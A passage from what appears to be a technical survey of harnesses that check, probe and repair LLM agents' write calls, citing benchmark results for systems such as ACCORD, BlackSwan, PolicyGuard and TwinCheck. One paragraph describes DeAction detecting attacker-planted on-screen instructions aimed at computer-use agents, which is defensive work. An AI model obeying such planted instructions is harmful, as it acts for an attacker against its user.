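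But when gpt-oss-120b was the agent, it only needed to be prompted to reconsider its calls. Flagging every write call once raised its score from 32% to 42%, as did flagging calls at random at the gate's usual rate, and the full gate did no better. Developers can run the same controls with their own agent to find out whether a checker's verdicts matter.

The choice of judge affected cost more than success rate. With four ordinary language models answering the same questions, GPT-4.1's average success rate on Airline rose from 53.3% to between 67.3% and 72.0%, about the same as with Kev-27B. Kev cost an estimated 0.17 cents per task, compared with 1.6 to 2.3 cents for the two judges with API prices. This estimate assumes a fully used GPU, which a small operator would not have.

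### Errors that the questions miss

The developers also tested Kev-27B on 260 labelled write calls from Airline, 101 of which were incorrect. It flagged 32 of the incorrect calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones, for a detection rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

Of the 101 incorrect calls, 42 violated none of the compiled questions, so even a better judge could not have caught every incorrect call. The questions came from the policy, which describes what the airline permits but not what a particular customer wants. The shop would have the same problem if a customer had two eligible orders and the agent refunded the wrong one. The policy allows both refunds, so a correct answer to "Is this order eligible?" would not reveal the mistake. A compiler can add general questions about the request, as JevAct's does, but it can't include a question for every detail a customer might specify.

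At least 27 other incorrect calls did violate a question, but the judge was not confident enough to flag them or the filter had removed the question. Long inputs made this worse for smaller judges. On inputs longer than 8,192 tokens, Kev-9B caught 2 of 32 incorrect calls, while Kev-27B caught 11.

### Why models misjudge arguments

An argument is hard to judge when the judge must first work out the correct value. In the refund call, the amount may come from an order record many steps back, and the currency may be a default that the customer never mentioned. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often reject correct values of this kind.

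They sorted values by their *derivation path*, which describes how a value gets from its source into the call. A value may appear in the part of the conversation that the judge sees, appear only in a part that the harness has cut, need a change of format, come from a default in the schema, or match no text at all. For each judge, they set the threshold at which it accepts 80% of all correct values. The *derivation gap* of a path *p* is then

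Gap(p) = A(visible) − A(p)

where A is the share of correct values on a path that the judge accepts.

Ma and colleagues tested seven judges on three sets of tool calls with known correct arguments. Two were scoring models, including Jev, the commercial decision model that Kev is patterned on, and five were open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In ComplexFuncBench, which has long tool results, the judges received only the first 1,000 characters of each result. They accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when those values appeared only in the missing text than when they were visible.

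Missing text can't explain all of this. In FC-RewardBench, where requests are short enough to show in full, the judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than visible values. The schema shown to the judges included the defaults, which were right about as often as visible values, so there was no good reason to reject them more often.

A controlled test shows that the judges relied instead on whether they could see the correct value. Ma and colleagues moved that value from the user's request into a list of eight entries returned by an earlier tool call. When the correct entry was near the top, the four judges distinguished right values from wrong ones with AUROC scores between 92 and 99.9. (AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a right value ranks above a wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing.) When the correct entry was last, and therefore cut from the text the judges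 saw, the scores fell to between 40 and 49. Scores below 50 mean that the judges tended to prefer a wrong value they could see to the right one they couldn't.

Showing three of the judges the full history solved this problem, but it didn't help with values that match no text in the history. A more effective remedy, DeRef, has a separate model read the full history and write a note giving each argument's expected value and its source. For the refund, the note might read, "The amount should be 25.00, the price of the mug in the order record." The judge then compares the proposed value with the note. DeRef raised all four judges' scores on all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. In the test with the hidden entry, their scores rose to between 98.4 and 99.6.

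The model that writes the note must not be given the proposed value. When it was given a wrong value, it named that value as the expected one up to six times as often as when the value was withheld.

The judge's reliance on the note is also a weakness. Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the note with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On the two benchmarks with real model errors, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. A judge given a reference mostly compares the proposed value with it, so the verdict is only as reliable as the reference. If code can read the price from the order record, the harness may as well compare the two numbers directly and use the judge only for values that need interpretation. Large frontier models, which Ma and colleagues did not test as judges, may be better at deriving values on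 their own.

### Compiled guards and judges that read the conversation

ToolGuard (Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) compiles a policy into Python guards, one set for each tool. The guards can look up records but do not receive the conversation. In *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a language model instead reads the conversation, the policy and a compiled checklist before each write call. It marks every requirement as met or not met, and if it blocks the call, it sends the agent instructions for what to do next.

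Of 43 requirements in the airline policy, Kang and colleagues found 29 that depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A guard that sees only the call can't check these, however clever its code. Let *A* be the call, *H* the history and *p* the probability that the call complies, given both. The smallest average squared error that such a guard can reach is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

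The first term would remain even if the guard saw the full history, and the second arises because it doesn't. Suppose the same refund call follows a request for a refund in 80% of conversations and a request for an exchange in 20%, and the history always shows which. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Without the history, the guard has to treat all these calls alike, so it either lets every mistaken refund through or blocks every correct one.

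Kang and colleagues compared the two systems on the 50 airline tasks, with each agent's own model as its PolicyGuard judge.

| Agent | Tasks solved in all four runs, no guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard blocked between 71% and 79% of write calls, and PolicyGuard between 37% and 58%. The difference mattered most for Sonnet. Of the 26 tasks in which the agent should make a change, Sonnet reliably solved 13 without a guard, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with PolicyGuard.

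In a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, removing the conversation from the judge's input reduced successful runs on those 26 tasks from 26% to zero. A separate judge also did better than self-review. GPT-5.4 reliably solved 29 tasks with PolicyGuard, 25 when it checked its own calls with the same policy and checklist, and 23 without a check.

These results come from PolicyGuard's developers and don't show that all compiled checks are inferior. NOMOS also compiles its rules, but its code takes facts from the user's messages too, such as a confirmation. It ignores the agent's claims, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. Its checks also take only microseconds, whereas Yu and colleagues' reimplementation of PolicyGuard lengthened airline conversations by 74%. For the shop, it makes sense to divide the work as in the refund rule above, using code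 wherever the records settle the matter and a model to interpret what the customer meant.

### Which calls deserve a check

All these systems concentrate on write calls, and *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for that choice. In τ-bench, write calls made up only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps. *SABER* compared the numbers of write and read calls in each run with those in a correct solution, and estimated how each difference affected the odds of success. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, one extra or missing write call multiplied the odds by 0.04, and one extra or missing read call multiplied them by 0.81. If the agent would otherwise succeed 75% of the time, its success rate would fall to 11% for the write call and 71% for the read call.

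The contrast is partly built into the benchmark, which compares the final database with the expected one, and a read call can't change the database. The analysis also counts calls regardless of their arguments. Still, a shop, too, cares mainly about whether its database ends up correct.

The SABER system has a second model describe each pending write call in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before the call. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, an open Qwen3 model solved 58.0% without either measure, 68.0% with the reminder, 68.7% with the confirmation and 78.7% with both. On retail tasks, each measure alone raised the score from 66.9% to almost 81%, but both together raised it to only 77.7%. The users in these tests were simulated, and real customers may click "yes" without reading, particularly if they have to confirm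 every change.

Checking only write calls does not catch agents that fail to act. On Telecom, where the main failure is giving up too early, PolicyGuard helped GPT-5.4 reliably solve only one more of the 114 tasks. JevAct made much larger gains there with a harness that also checks hand-offs, although the experiment does not isolate the effect of those checks. *PolicyGuide* (2026), the successor to PolicyGuard, compiles the policy into a graph of required steps and tracks the customer's open requests across the conversation. It can therefore guide the agent through steps that come before a write call or don't involve one. It raised pass^4 by an average of 20 points.

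A harness can also check write calls selectively. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, discussed earlier, tested a checker that stops when further checking is no longer worthwhile. On ToolSandbox, a simulated tool environment, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy and let just as many safe actions proceed.

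## Gathering evidence before a write call runs

A user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent finds a bill for 120 euros and an invitation that lists six people, including the user, so it proposes requesting 20 euros from each of the other five. The proposal matches both documents and the division is correct, but one guest cancelled in a text message that the agent has not read. The agent should request 24 euros from each of the four others who attended.

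*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, without the amounts, to show that a wrong action can pass every test of whether it is right. A payment app would process all five requests without an error. A rule for this case would also be hard to write in advance, because the request doesn't mention text messages. A checker can only find the mistake by looking for information that the agent had not identified as necessary. Read calls make this possible because they change nothing, so the harness can run them while the write call is pending.

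### Judging an action from the history alone

Two earlier checkers use only what the agent has already seen. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) presents InferAct, which prompts a language model to infer the agent's task from its actions and their results. It then uses a second prompt to check whether completing that task would also complete the user's. The inferred task can be more specific than the user's, but not less. For example, buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs satisfies a request for a vanity bench, but buying any vanity bench does not satisfy a request for a grey one. If the check fails, the harness alerts the user. InferAct runs only before actions that a developer has marked as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now".

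*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a checker for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. A quick model call approves actions that obviously belong to the task. A longer analysis checks the rest for instructions an attacker has planted on the screen and predicts what each action would do. If it flags an action, the agent receives the analysis and tries again.

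Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 labelled actions, 44% of which did not serve the user's request. With its best model, DeAction caught 76.8% of these bad actions, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. They also adapted InferAct to this test, and 47% to 56% of its flags were correct, depending on the model. Flagging every action would have been correct 44% of the time, so InferAct's flags carried little information here.

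DeAction helped mainly against attacks. With an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut the share of successful attacks from 60% to 6%. On ordinary computer tasks, the same agent's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while two other agents gained 0.6 and 4.7 points.

Neither checker could catch the mistake in the dinner bill, because the cancellation is not in the agent's history or on the payment screen.

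### ACCORD: probing before approval

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that an agent never fetched from facts that it fetched but overlooked. They examined 30 failed runs of GPT-5 mini on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, such as email, payments and shopping, filled with a fictional user's data. Unfetched facts were the main cause of failure in 11 runs and overlooked facts in 10. In one task, a user wants to buy everything on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three unrelated items. An agent that orders without looking in the cart buys those too.

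ACCORD adds a second model role, the *grounding agent*, which works in three steps:

1. **Intercept.** The harness holds every write call. In AppWorld it can recognise them automatically, because each call's type shows whether it fetches or changes data.
2. **Probe.** The grounding agent receives the request, the history and the pending action. It quotes each constraint in the request, looks for evidence in the history, and makes read-only calls to find whatever is missing.
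3. **Approve or reject.** If it approves the action, the harness runs it. If it rejects the action, the harness removes the attempt from the history, adds the evidence, and asks the agent for a new action.

The agent receives only observations, without the grounding agent's opinion of the action. If the evidence is inconclusive, the grounding agent has instructions to approve.

On AppWorld's harder tasks, ACCORD raised the share that GPT-5 mini solved from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. Most of GPT-5 mini's gain came from instructions that ACCORD adds to the main agent's prompt, to explore the apps first and to inspect actual content instead of guessing. These instructions alone raised the score to 60.4%. The grounding agent's intercepting and probing added another 2.2 points, and 6.0 points on the easier tasks. A developer should therefore try the instructions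 first, since adding them takes almost no effort.

The timing of the reads also matters. When Jiang and colleagues told the agent only to explore at the start, its score on the easier tasks fell from 63.7% to 61.9%. They suggest that the agent gathers facts before it knows what it will write, and that the useful ones are far back in the history by the time it acts. Scores also fell on both sets of tasks when the model refined each write without looking anything up, much as they did with self-review in the planning experiments described earlier.

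### BlackSwan: looking for evidence against the action

Oh and colleagues argue that a checker like ACCORD looks mostly for support. Their own system, BlackSwan, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while one black swan disproves it. Before each write call, the model goes through these steps:

1. **Expect.** It states what this action should achieve, leaving aside the rest of the task.
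2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. Each must concern something that affects the call, such as an argument, and a read call must be able to settle it. The model can't look anything up yet.
3. **Test.** It makes read-only calls and then marks every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.
4. **Run or redraft.** If it has confirmed no suspicion, the harness runs the action. Otherwise the agent writes a new action using the evidence, and the steps start again.

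For the dinner bill, one suspicion might be that someone invited did not come, which would give the model a reason to search the user's messages.

The verdict "deferred" covers suspicions that no read call can settle, such as a network failure during the payment. BlackSwan lets the action run despite these suspicions, as ACCORD does when the evidence is inconclusive. Like JevAct, BlackSwan also limits revisions. After three redrafts of a step, the harness runs the last one even if the model has confirmed a suspicion about it.

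One recorded task shows how the two systems differ. A user has an alarm for each work meeting and wants to disable the alarms for meetings that colleagues have cancelled by email. In both systems, the agent searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails and proposed deleting an alarm. Both checkers flagged the deletion because the user had asked to disable the alarms, not delete them.

With ACCORD, the agent then disabled two alarms and tried to end the task. The grounding agent looked for missed cancellations, but it searched for "cancel", found the same two and approved. BlackSwan listed the suspicion that other colleagues had worded their cancellations differently, so it searched for phrases such as "cannot make". It found a third email, titled "Skip this time?", and the agent disabled all three alarms. Oh et al. picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the systems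 differ. It does show that an extra read helps little if it repeats the assumption behind the original mistake.

### The comparison on AppWorld

The main comparison uses AppWorld's 417 challenge tasks, which require apps that don't appear in the training tasks. A task counts as solved only if the agent's result passes all of the benchmark's tests. The agent was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Oh and colleagues ran each of their configurations three times.

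| System | Solved, thinking on | Solved, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no checks | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD, as published | 69.8% | not reported |
| ACCORD, reimplemented, one worked example in the prompt | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| ACCORD, reimplemented, three worked examples | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| BlackSwan, one worked example | 84.7% | 81.5% |

ACCORD's code was not public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt the system from its paper and had to choose details such as the number of probes per check. In their main comparison, every system gets one worked example, and ACCORD scores 63.5%. With three examples, the same reimplementation slightly exceeds the published score, so it is probably faithful to the original, and the lower score is mostly due to the shorter prompt. BlackSwan still leads the three-example version by 12.8 points with thinking on.

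The baselines differ too. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, ReAct solved 63.1% of these tasks with the same model, so ACCORD's published gain is 6.7 points. The gain in the reimplementation with one example is fairly close, at 5.1 points.

BlackSwan solved more tasks with thinking off than any of the other systems did with thinking on, so extra reasoning alone is unlikely to explain its lead. It also raised the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 38.1% to 50.8%.

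This reimplementation appears to be the only published test of ACCORD by another team. BlackSwan seems to have been tested only by its developers so far.

### Why writing down the suspicions matters

BlackSwan differs from ACCORD in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that looking for counter-evidence is what helps. A separate experiment, with thinking off, varied two choices within BlackSwan: whether the model lists what could be wrong or what must be true, and whether it writes the list before testing or builds it during testing.

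| | List written before testing | No list written |
|---|---|---|
| What could be wrong? (refutation) | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true? (confirmation) | 76.0% | 72.6% |

The direction of the question makes practically no difference without a written list. When there is a list, the share of tasks solved is 5.6 points higher with refutation than with confirmation. Writing the list raises that share by 8.9 points for refutation and 3.4 for confirmation.

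A likely reason is that a model that raises and tests doubts at the same time tends to raise those it can easily dismiss. Once the list is fixed, the model has to judge every doubt on it, including those that are hard to dismiss. Scientists preregister hypotheses for the same reason. Oh and colleagues take the idea from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), where one agent designs tests of a scientific hypothesis and another carries them out.

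Choosing refutation over confirmation accounts for at most 5.6 of the 33.6 points between ReAct and the full BlackSwan system. ReAct solved 48.0% of the tasks with thinking off, and even the weakest of the four versions of BlackSwan did almost 25 points better. That part of the gain must come from what all four versions share, such as read-only probing, redrafting and a different starting prompt. The exact effect of choosing refutation is uncertain, because the experiment gives no measure of variation between runs and BlackSwan's score in the main comparison had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

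In 53.1% of the tasks that ACCORD failed, its checks never read anything from the app where the error occurred. The figure for BlackSwan was 11.3%.

### How checking writes reduced omissions

A checker of pending actions has nothing to check when the agent never proposes a necessary action. Such omissions were the most common error for every system on AppWorld. Even so, BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, and ACCORD left fewer than ReAct.

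A proposed write may cover only part of what the user asked for, as with the two alarms. BlackSwan prompts the model to consider whether the task names more items than the action covers, so checking one write can reveal that another is missing.

The second way uses the call that ends the task, which both systems treat as a write. Before this call, BlackSwan checks which parts of the task are unfinished. The model has already matched the words of the request to the available tools, and the harness flags any matching write tools that the agent hasn't used. BlackSwan rejected the final call in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD's final check rejected it in 1.8% and 4.1%, so it didn't help distinguish failures from successes.

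The final check probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. It intervened in 2.9% of successes, so it rescued at most two or three tasks in 100. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from doubts about earlier writes.

In a shop, the agent's closing message is the equivalent of the final call. If a customer asked for a refund and a change of address, a check at that point could catch an agent that has only issued the refund.

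### The price of a suspicious checker

BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. Oh and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected actions were right. In terms of the break-even formula, false alarms may well be common, but the success rate rose so much that few can have led to a wrong action, so they mainly add work.

On three of the models tested, BlackSwan solved 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as ReAct at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The 1.5 counts only output tokens, and the lowest figure with input tokens included is 2.3. The 9.4 is for Qwen3.5-27B, the model in the main comparison. At a uniform price per token, ReAct cost 4.7 cents per challenge task, ACCORD 13.0 cents and BlackSwan 44.7 cents.

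BlackSwan is more expensive than ACCORD overall, but its extra cost per additional task solved is slightly lower, at about $1.50 compared with $1.60. With GLM-5.3-Flash, which solved 77.5% of the tasks without any checks, each additional success cost about $5.40. A developer using a weak model may gain more from switching to a better one than from checking every write.

Ambiguous requests add to the cost. Suppose one guest came to the dinner but only had a drink. Whether that person should pay a full share is a question for the user, and no message or receipt may answer it. If the model keeps reading "split the bill" in a different way from the action it has just proposed, it can raise the same objection to one draft after another. BlackSwan's instructions try to limit this by telling the model to defer a suspicion that only interprets the request differently, but Oh and colleagues still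 list repeated objections as a limitation. They suggest treating a recurring suspicion as a sign that the agent should ask the user. (InferAct avoids the problem by assuming that every request is clear.)

### When probing lowers the success rate

ACCORD did worse than ReAct on three of the other models that Oh and colleagues tried. These are the results on the challenge tasks:

| Model | ReAct | ACCORD | BlackSwan |
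|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 34.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and ACCORD's loss with GLM-5.3-Flash was only three tasks. The loss with Qwen3-4B is harder to dismiss, because its score on the easier tasks fell from 23.2% to 14.9%. A small model may judge its own writes poorly, though BlackSwan more than doubled the same model's score on the challenge tasks. In their own tests, Jiang and colleagues found gains with every model, including a small one on household tasks.

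Another reason for caution is that a harness can make an agent safer but much less useful, as a separate group's paper, *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, shows. The paper also uses AppWorld, but it tests neither ACCORD nor BlackSwan. Its agents act on remembered facts that may be out of date, and its checks are not perfectly reliable. Checking before every write reduced harmful actions from 18.95% to 6.32%, but it let only 55% of the safe actions through, and the share of tasks solved fell from 35.5% to 11.0%.

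Selective probing did less damage. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes EnvProbe, which scores the agent's beliefs by factors such as their importance to the task and their age. It checks the highest-scoring belief if the score exceeds a threshold and the probe budget allows, then has the agent plan again. An adapted version solved 23.0% of the tasks in the memory experiment, but 17.37% of its actions were harmful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proposes a checker that probes only when the result could change the decision. It solved 28.0% of the tasks, and 7.89% of its actions were harmful.

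*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) offers a simple way to think about when to look. In one of its problems, a prize is in one of several boxes, and the agent can inspect a box or commit to one. The reward for choosing correctly after *T* inspections is γᵀ, where γ is less than 1. With two boxes, one inspection always reveals the answer, so inspecting is worth γ. Committing at once is worth *p*, the probability that the agent's best guess is right. The agent should therefore inspect when

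γ > p

If a customer has two eligible orders and the agent is 80% sure which one to refund, checking the record is worthwhile as long as it costs less than a fifth of the value of getting the refund right. A database lookup almost always costs less than that.

This rule evaluates one probe at a time, so it can give the wrong answer when a decision depends on two facts. Suppose the shop allows a refund only if the item has come back to the warehouse and the customer has not already received a replacement. If both facts are in doubt, confirming just one may not justify the refund, so a checker that values each probe separately would run neither probe and refuse the refund. On ToolSandbox, the memory checker approved only 17.0% of safe actions when it valued probes singly. When it could also evaluate pairs of probes, it approved all the safe actions and still let no harmful action through, but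 its average spending on checks rose about twentyfold.

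## Repairing a flagged action

When a check flags an action, the harness can correct it with a fixed rule, replace a single argument or tool, prompt the model again with feedback, ask the user, or stop. The best option depends on what information the harness has about the right action, and a check often shows only that the proposed one is wrong.

| Repair | What the harness must know | When it is safe | Refund example |
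|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by rule | The correction | Only one correction is possible | Turn `"25.00"` into `25.00` |
| Substitute one argument or tool | Which part is wrong, and what should replace it | The records or the conversation support exactly one replacement | Use the order number from the customer's latest message |
| Ask the model again | What is wrong and, if possible, what would be valid | The new action has to pass the same checks | The amount exceeds what the shop still owes |
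| Ask the user | Which fact is missing | Only the user knows it, and the policy allows every option on offer | "Would you like a refund or a new mug?" |
| Stop | That no permitted action would achieve the purpose of the call | Stopping leaves no change half finished | The shop has already refunded the order |

### Repairing a plan by rule

Rules can repair whole plans as well as single values, such as an amount with the wrong type. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system that translates a written task into a formal planning problem and revises the result until a validation program accepts the plan. Five of its 21 components repair plans without a language model. They swap arguments, reorder steps, remove duplicates, cut any steps after the goal is reached, and call a conventional planning program to fill gaps.

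HALO adapts these routines from *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), which demonstrates them on a puzzle with three blocks. Block c is on block a, block b is on the table, and the goal is to put b on c. The plan in the second column, which a Gemma 4 model wrote, fails immediately because the "pick up" action works only on blocks that are on the table.

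| Step | Model's plan | First two steps moved to the end | Blocks renamed (a→c, b→a, c→b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up c | Stack b on c | Stack a on b |
| 2 | Stack c on a | Stack a on b | Stack c on a |
| 3 | Stack b on c | Pick up c | Pick up b |
| 4 | Stack a on b | Stack c on a | Stack b on c |

The first two steps of the rearranged plan are impossible because the arm isn't holding a block. Removing them leaves a correct plan, which is to pick up b and stack it on c.

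However, the program chose this order and these names by comparing the model's plan with a correct one, which a live harness doesn't have. Armony and colleagues use the method to measure how far a bad plan is from a good one, and say it isn't meant as a repair strategy. HALO can still test each variant without a correct plan, because its validator has a formal statement of the goal. A shop usually has no such statement of what the customer wants. If its harness changed order 4711 to 4712 because that made every step executable, it could refund the wrong order. Reordering is safer when one step clearly needs another's result, as a refund needs the price from the order lookup.

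These repairs also help less with newer models. On two-step tasks, they raised the success rate of 2025 models by 27.6% in relative terms, and that of 2026 models by 11.1%. On six-step tasks, the gain fell from 13.5% to zero.

### Substituting one argument or call

TwinCheck, which Dai and Huang (2026), in *TwinCheck*, present as a way to avoid unnecessary repairs, considers a replacement only if the agent's history supports a specific explanation of the error. Any of three conditions is enough:

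- **Unrequested reversal.** The action would undo a step that has just succeeded, such as unlocking an account that the agent has just locked, and the user's latest message doesn't ask for this. TwinCheck deletes the call.
- **Outdated argument.** One argument repeats a value from earlier in the conversation, and the latest message contains exactly one different value of the same type. TwinCheck inserts the new value.
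- **Repeated failure.** The agent repeats a failed call with the same arguments, and no other call has succeeded since. A model then writes an alternative.

Suppose a customer asks about order 4711 and then writes, "Please refund 4712." If the agent proposes a refund for 4711, TwinCheck can substitute 4712 because it is the only different order number in the latest message. If that message mentions two other orders, TwinCheck leaves the argument unchanged because either could be the right replacement. The rule can cause a wrong substitution, since "4712 arrived safely, by the way" also contains exactly one different order number.

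A second model call, the verifier, is meant to catch such mistakes. It compares the original action with the replacement without being told which is which. Models that judge pairs are often influenced by the order of the options, so the verifier judges the pair in both orders. It scores each action from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as whether the action fits the goal and whether its arguments are valid. The harness combines the scores into

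quality = Σ wₖ · sₖ / 4 − 0.45 · f

Here sₖ is the score on criterion *k*, the weights wₖ add up to 1, and *f* is 1 if the verifier labels the action a fatal error and 0 otherwise. Negative results count as zero. An action that scores 3 on every criterion but is labeled a fatal error gets 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30.

The harness substitutes the replacement only if the verifier rates it above the original in both orders, with a confidence of at least 0.98 and a quality lead of at least 0.50. The verifier must also label the original a fatal error and the replacement free of one. Because both judgements come from the same model output, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate outputs would be.

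On 159 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, TwinCheck raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol from 45.3% to 58.5%. It rescued 21 tasks and made none fail. Dai and Huang replayed the agent's original actions up to the first replacement, so differences between runs before that point can't explain the gain. On a second set of 160 tasks, TwinCheck rescued another 16.

But all 37 rescues came from deleting the same call, `releaseBrakePedal`. In one task, a user wants to start a car's engine to check the fuel. The agent presses the brake, starts the engine and proposes releasing the brake, but the benchmark requires the pedal to stay pressed. It is debatable whether releasing it would be a mistake outside this benchmark. The result shows that a narrow rule can fix a recurring error, but it is weak evidence about other substitutions. The verifier approved all 71 replacements it checked,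 so it contributed nothing here.

A follow-up on 361 tasks tried a wider range of repairs, all written by a model. Making all 195 proposed repairs rescued 16 tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed, but broke 10 that it would otherwise have solved. The best of several verifiers accepted 83 of the repairs, which kept nine of the rescues and broke no tasks. Dai and Huang had developed that verifier on these same tasks, so it may do worse on others. In another experiment, a set of 76 repairs would have rescued 35 tasks and broken two, but the verifier rejected every repair that would have rescued a task.

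### What feedback should contain

If the harness can't work out the correction, it can prompt the agent's model for a new action. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested what feedback the harness should give the model. Ray and Goyal generated 50 text adventure games with TextWorld, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and could try again, for up to four attempts in total.

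In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The basic feedback included only the fact that this command was invalid. A fuller version also gave the command's location in the plan, the rejected text and up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point. The model used one of these, "take spork from type 4 chest", in its next plan and won the game.

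| Feedback | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information in JSON | 72% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from including the valid commands. With only the location and the rejected command, the model could tell where it had gone wrong but had to guess a replacement. The success rate was practically the same whether the information was in prose or JSON, although the models needed somewhat fewer attempts with JSON.

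The effect is even clearer when we exclude the games that the models won on their first attempt. With the basic message, Qwen won 14% of the remaining games and Llama won 5%. With the full JSON feedback, they won 66% and 51%. These percentages correspond to *r*, the repair rate in the break-even formula, so a better message can make a check worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be.

Giving Qwen more attempts did not make up for giving it less information. On 15 of the games, it won four with the basic message, whether it had four, six or eight attempts. With the full feedback, it won eight games with two attempts, 11 with four and 12 with eight. Part of the reason may be that the models always chose the most probable next token. If a model repeats a rejected plan and gets the same message, its next input may be the same as its last, in which case its output will be too. But in a separate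 test where Qwen's choices were partly random, it won only five or six of 20 games with the basic message, compared with 14 to 16 with the full feedback.

The gain may be smaller on other tasks. Both models are small by current standards, and in a two-step game, a list of valid commands can easily include the winning one. Agents that can look up alternatives themselves may also need less help, as with the coding agents that nearly always fixed the faults StateMirror flagged.

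Feedback also can't help with an error that the check misses. When Ray and Goyal had Qwen write 15 short programs and checked each with a single test, all 15 passed. One was wrong, but the model was never asked to repair it.

### A poor and a good message for the refund

Suppose order 4711 contained a mug for 25 euros and a teapot for 40, and the shop has already refunded the teapot. The agent now proposes a refund of 65 euros. A poor message would be:

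```
Error: refund rejected.
```

The agent can't tell whether the amount, the order or the customer's eligibility is the problem. It might try 40 euros next, or tell the customer that no refund is possible. A good message answers these questions:

```
issue_refund did not run, and nothing has changed.
Problem: amount is 65.00, but only 25.00 is still refundable.
Already refunded: teapot, 40.00.
Not yet refunded: mug, 25.00.
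```

Code can generate this message from the order record. The first line matters because without it, the agent may tell the customer the wrong thing or waste a step checking whether the payment went through.

The message gives the maximum refund but doesn't present it as the amount the customer should get, because a model is likely to copy a value that the harness presents as correct. If the customer wants a new mug, "the correct amount is 25.00" would steer the agent towards a refund that is still wrong but passes the amount check. If several actions are valid, the message should list all of them. If no refund is possible, it can list other options, such as explaining the policy or handing the case to a colleague.

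If no rule can generate the feedback, a model can write it. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes a critic that inspects a copy of the environment with read-only calls, writes a critique and proposes a corrected next step. In another variant, the harness tells the agent that its next action "has been decided". This keeps the agent from noticing a bad correction, so it's best kept for cases where the evidence is conclusive.

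### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models could correct themselves without outside help. Aman Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Jie Huang and colleagues then found that without external feedback, models often failed to improve their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Kaya Stechly and colleagues later found that self-criticism made plans worse, while reliable external checkers improved them.

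Later work mostly supports the sceptics, who doubt that revision helps without new information. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated a version of Self-Refine on planning tasks, in which the model checked its own plans only for errors such as unknown names and bad formatting. This used about five times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, and improved the success rate of only one of four models, by five percentage points. Dai and Huang asked GPT-5.6 Sol to revise its own actions in the situations where TwinCheck would intervene. This rescued two tasks and harmed none, while TwinCheck's rules rescued 21.

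Self-correction can still help when the first answer is usually wrong, as in the planning experiments by Sun and colleagues described earlier. A harness can make a successful correction more likely by giving the model evidence it didn't have the first time, such as a fresh order record or a list of valid options.

### Invalid actions and unproductive ones

An agent can also go wrong through a series of valid actions, such as running the same search repeatedly. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) handles such a series differently from an invalid call.

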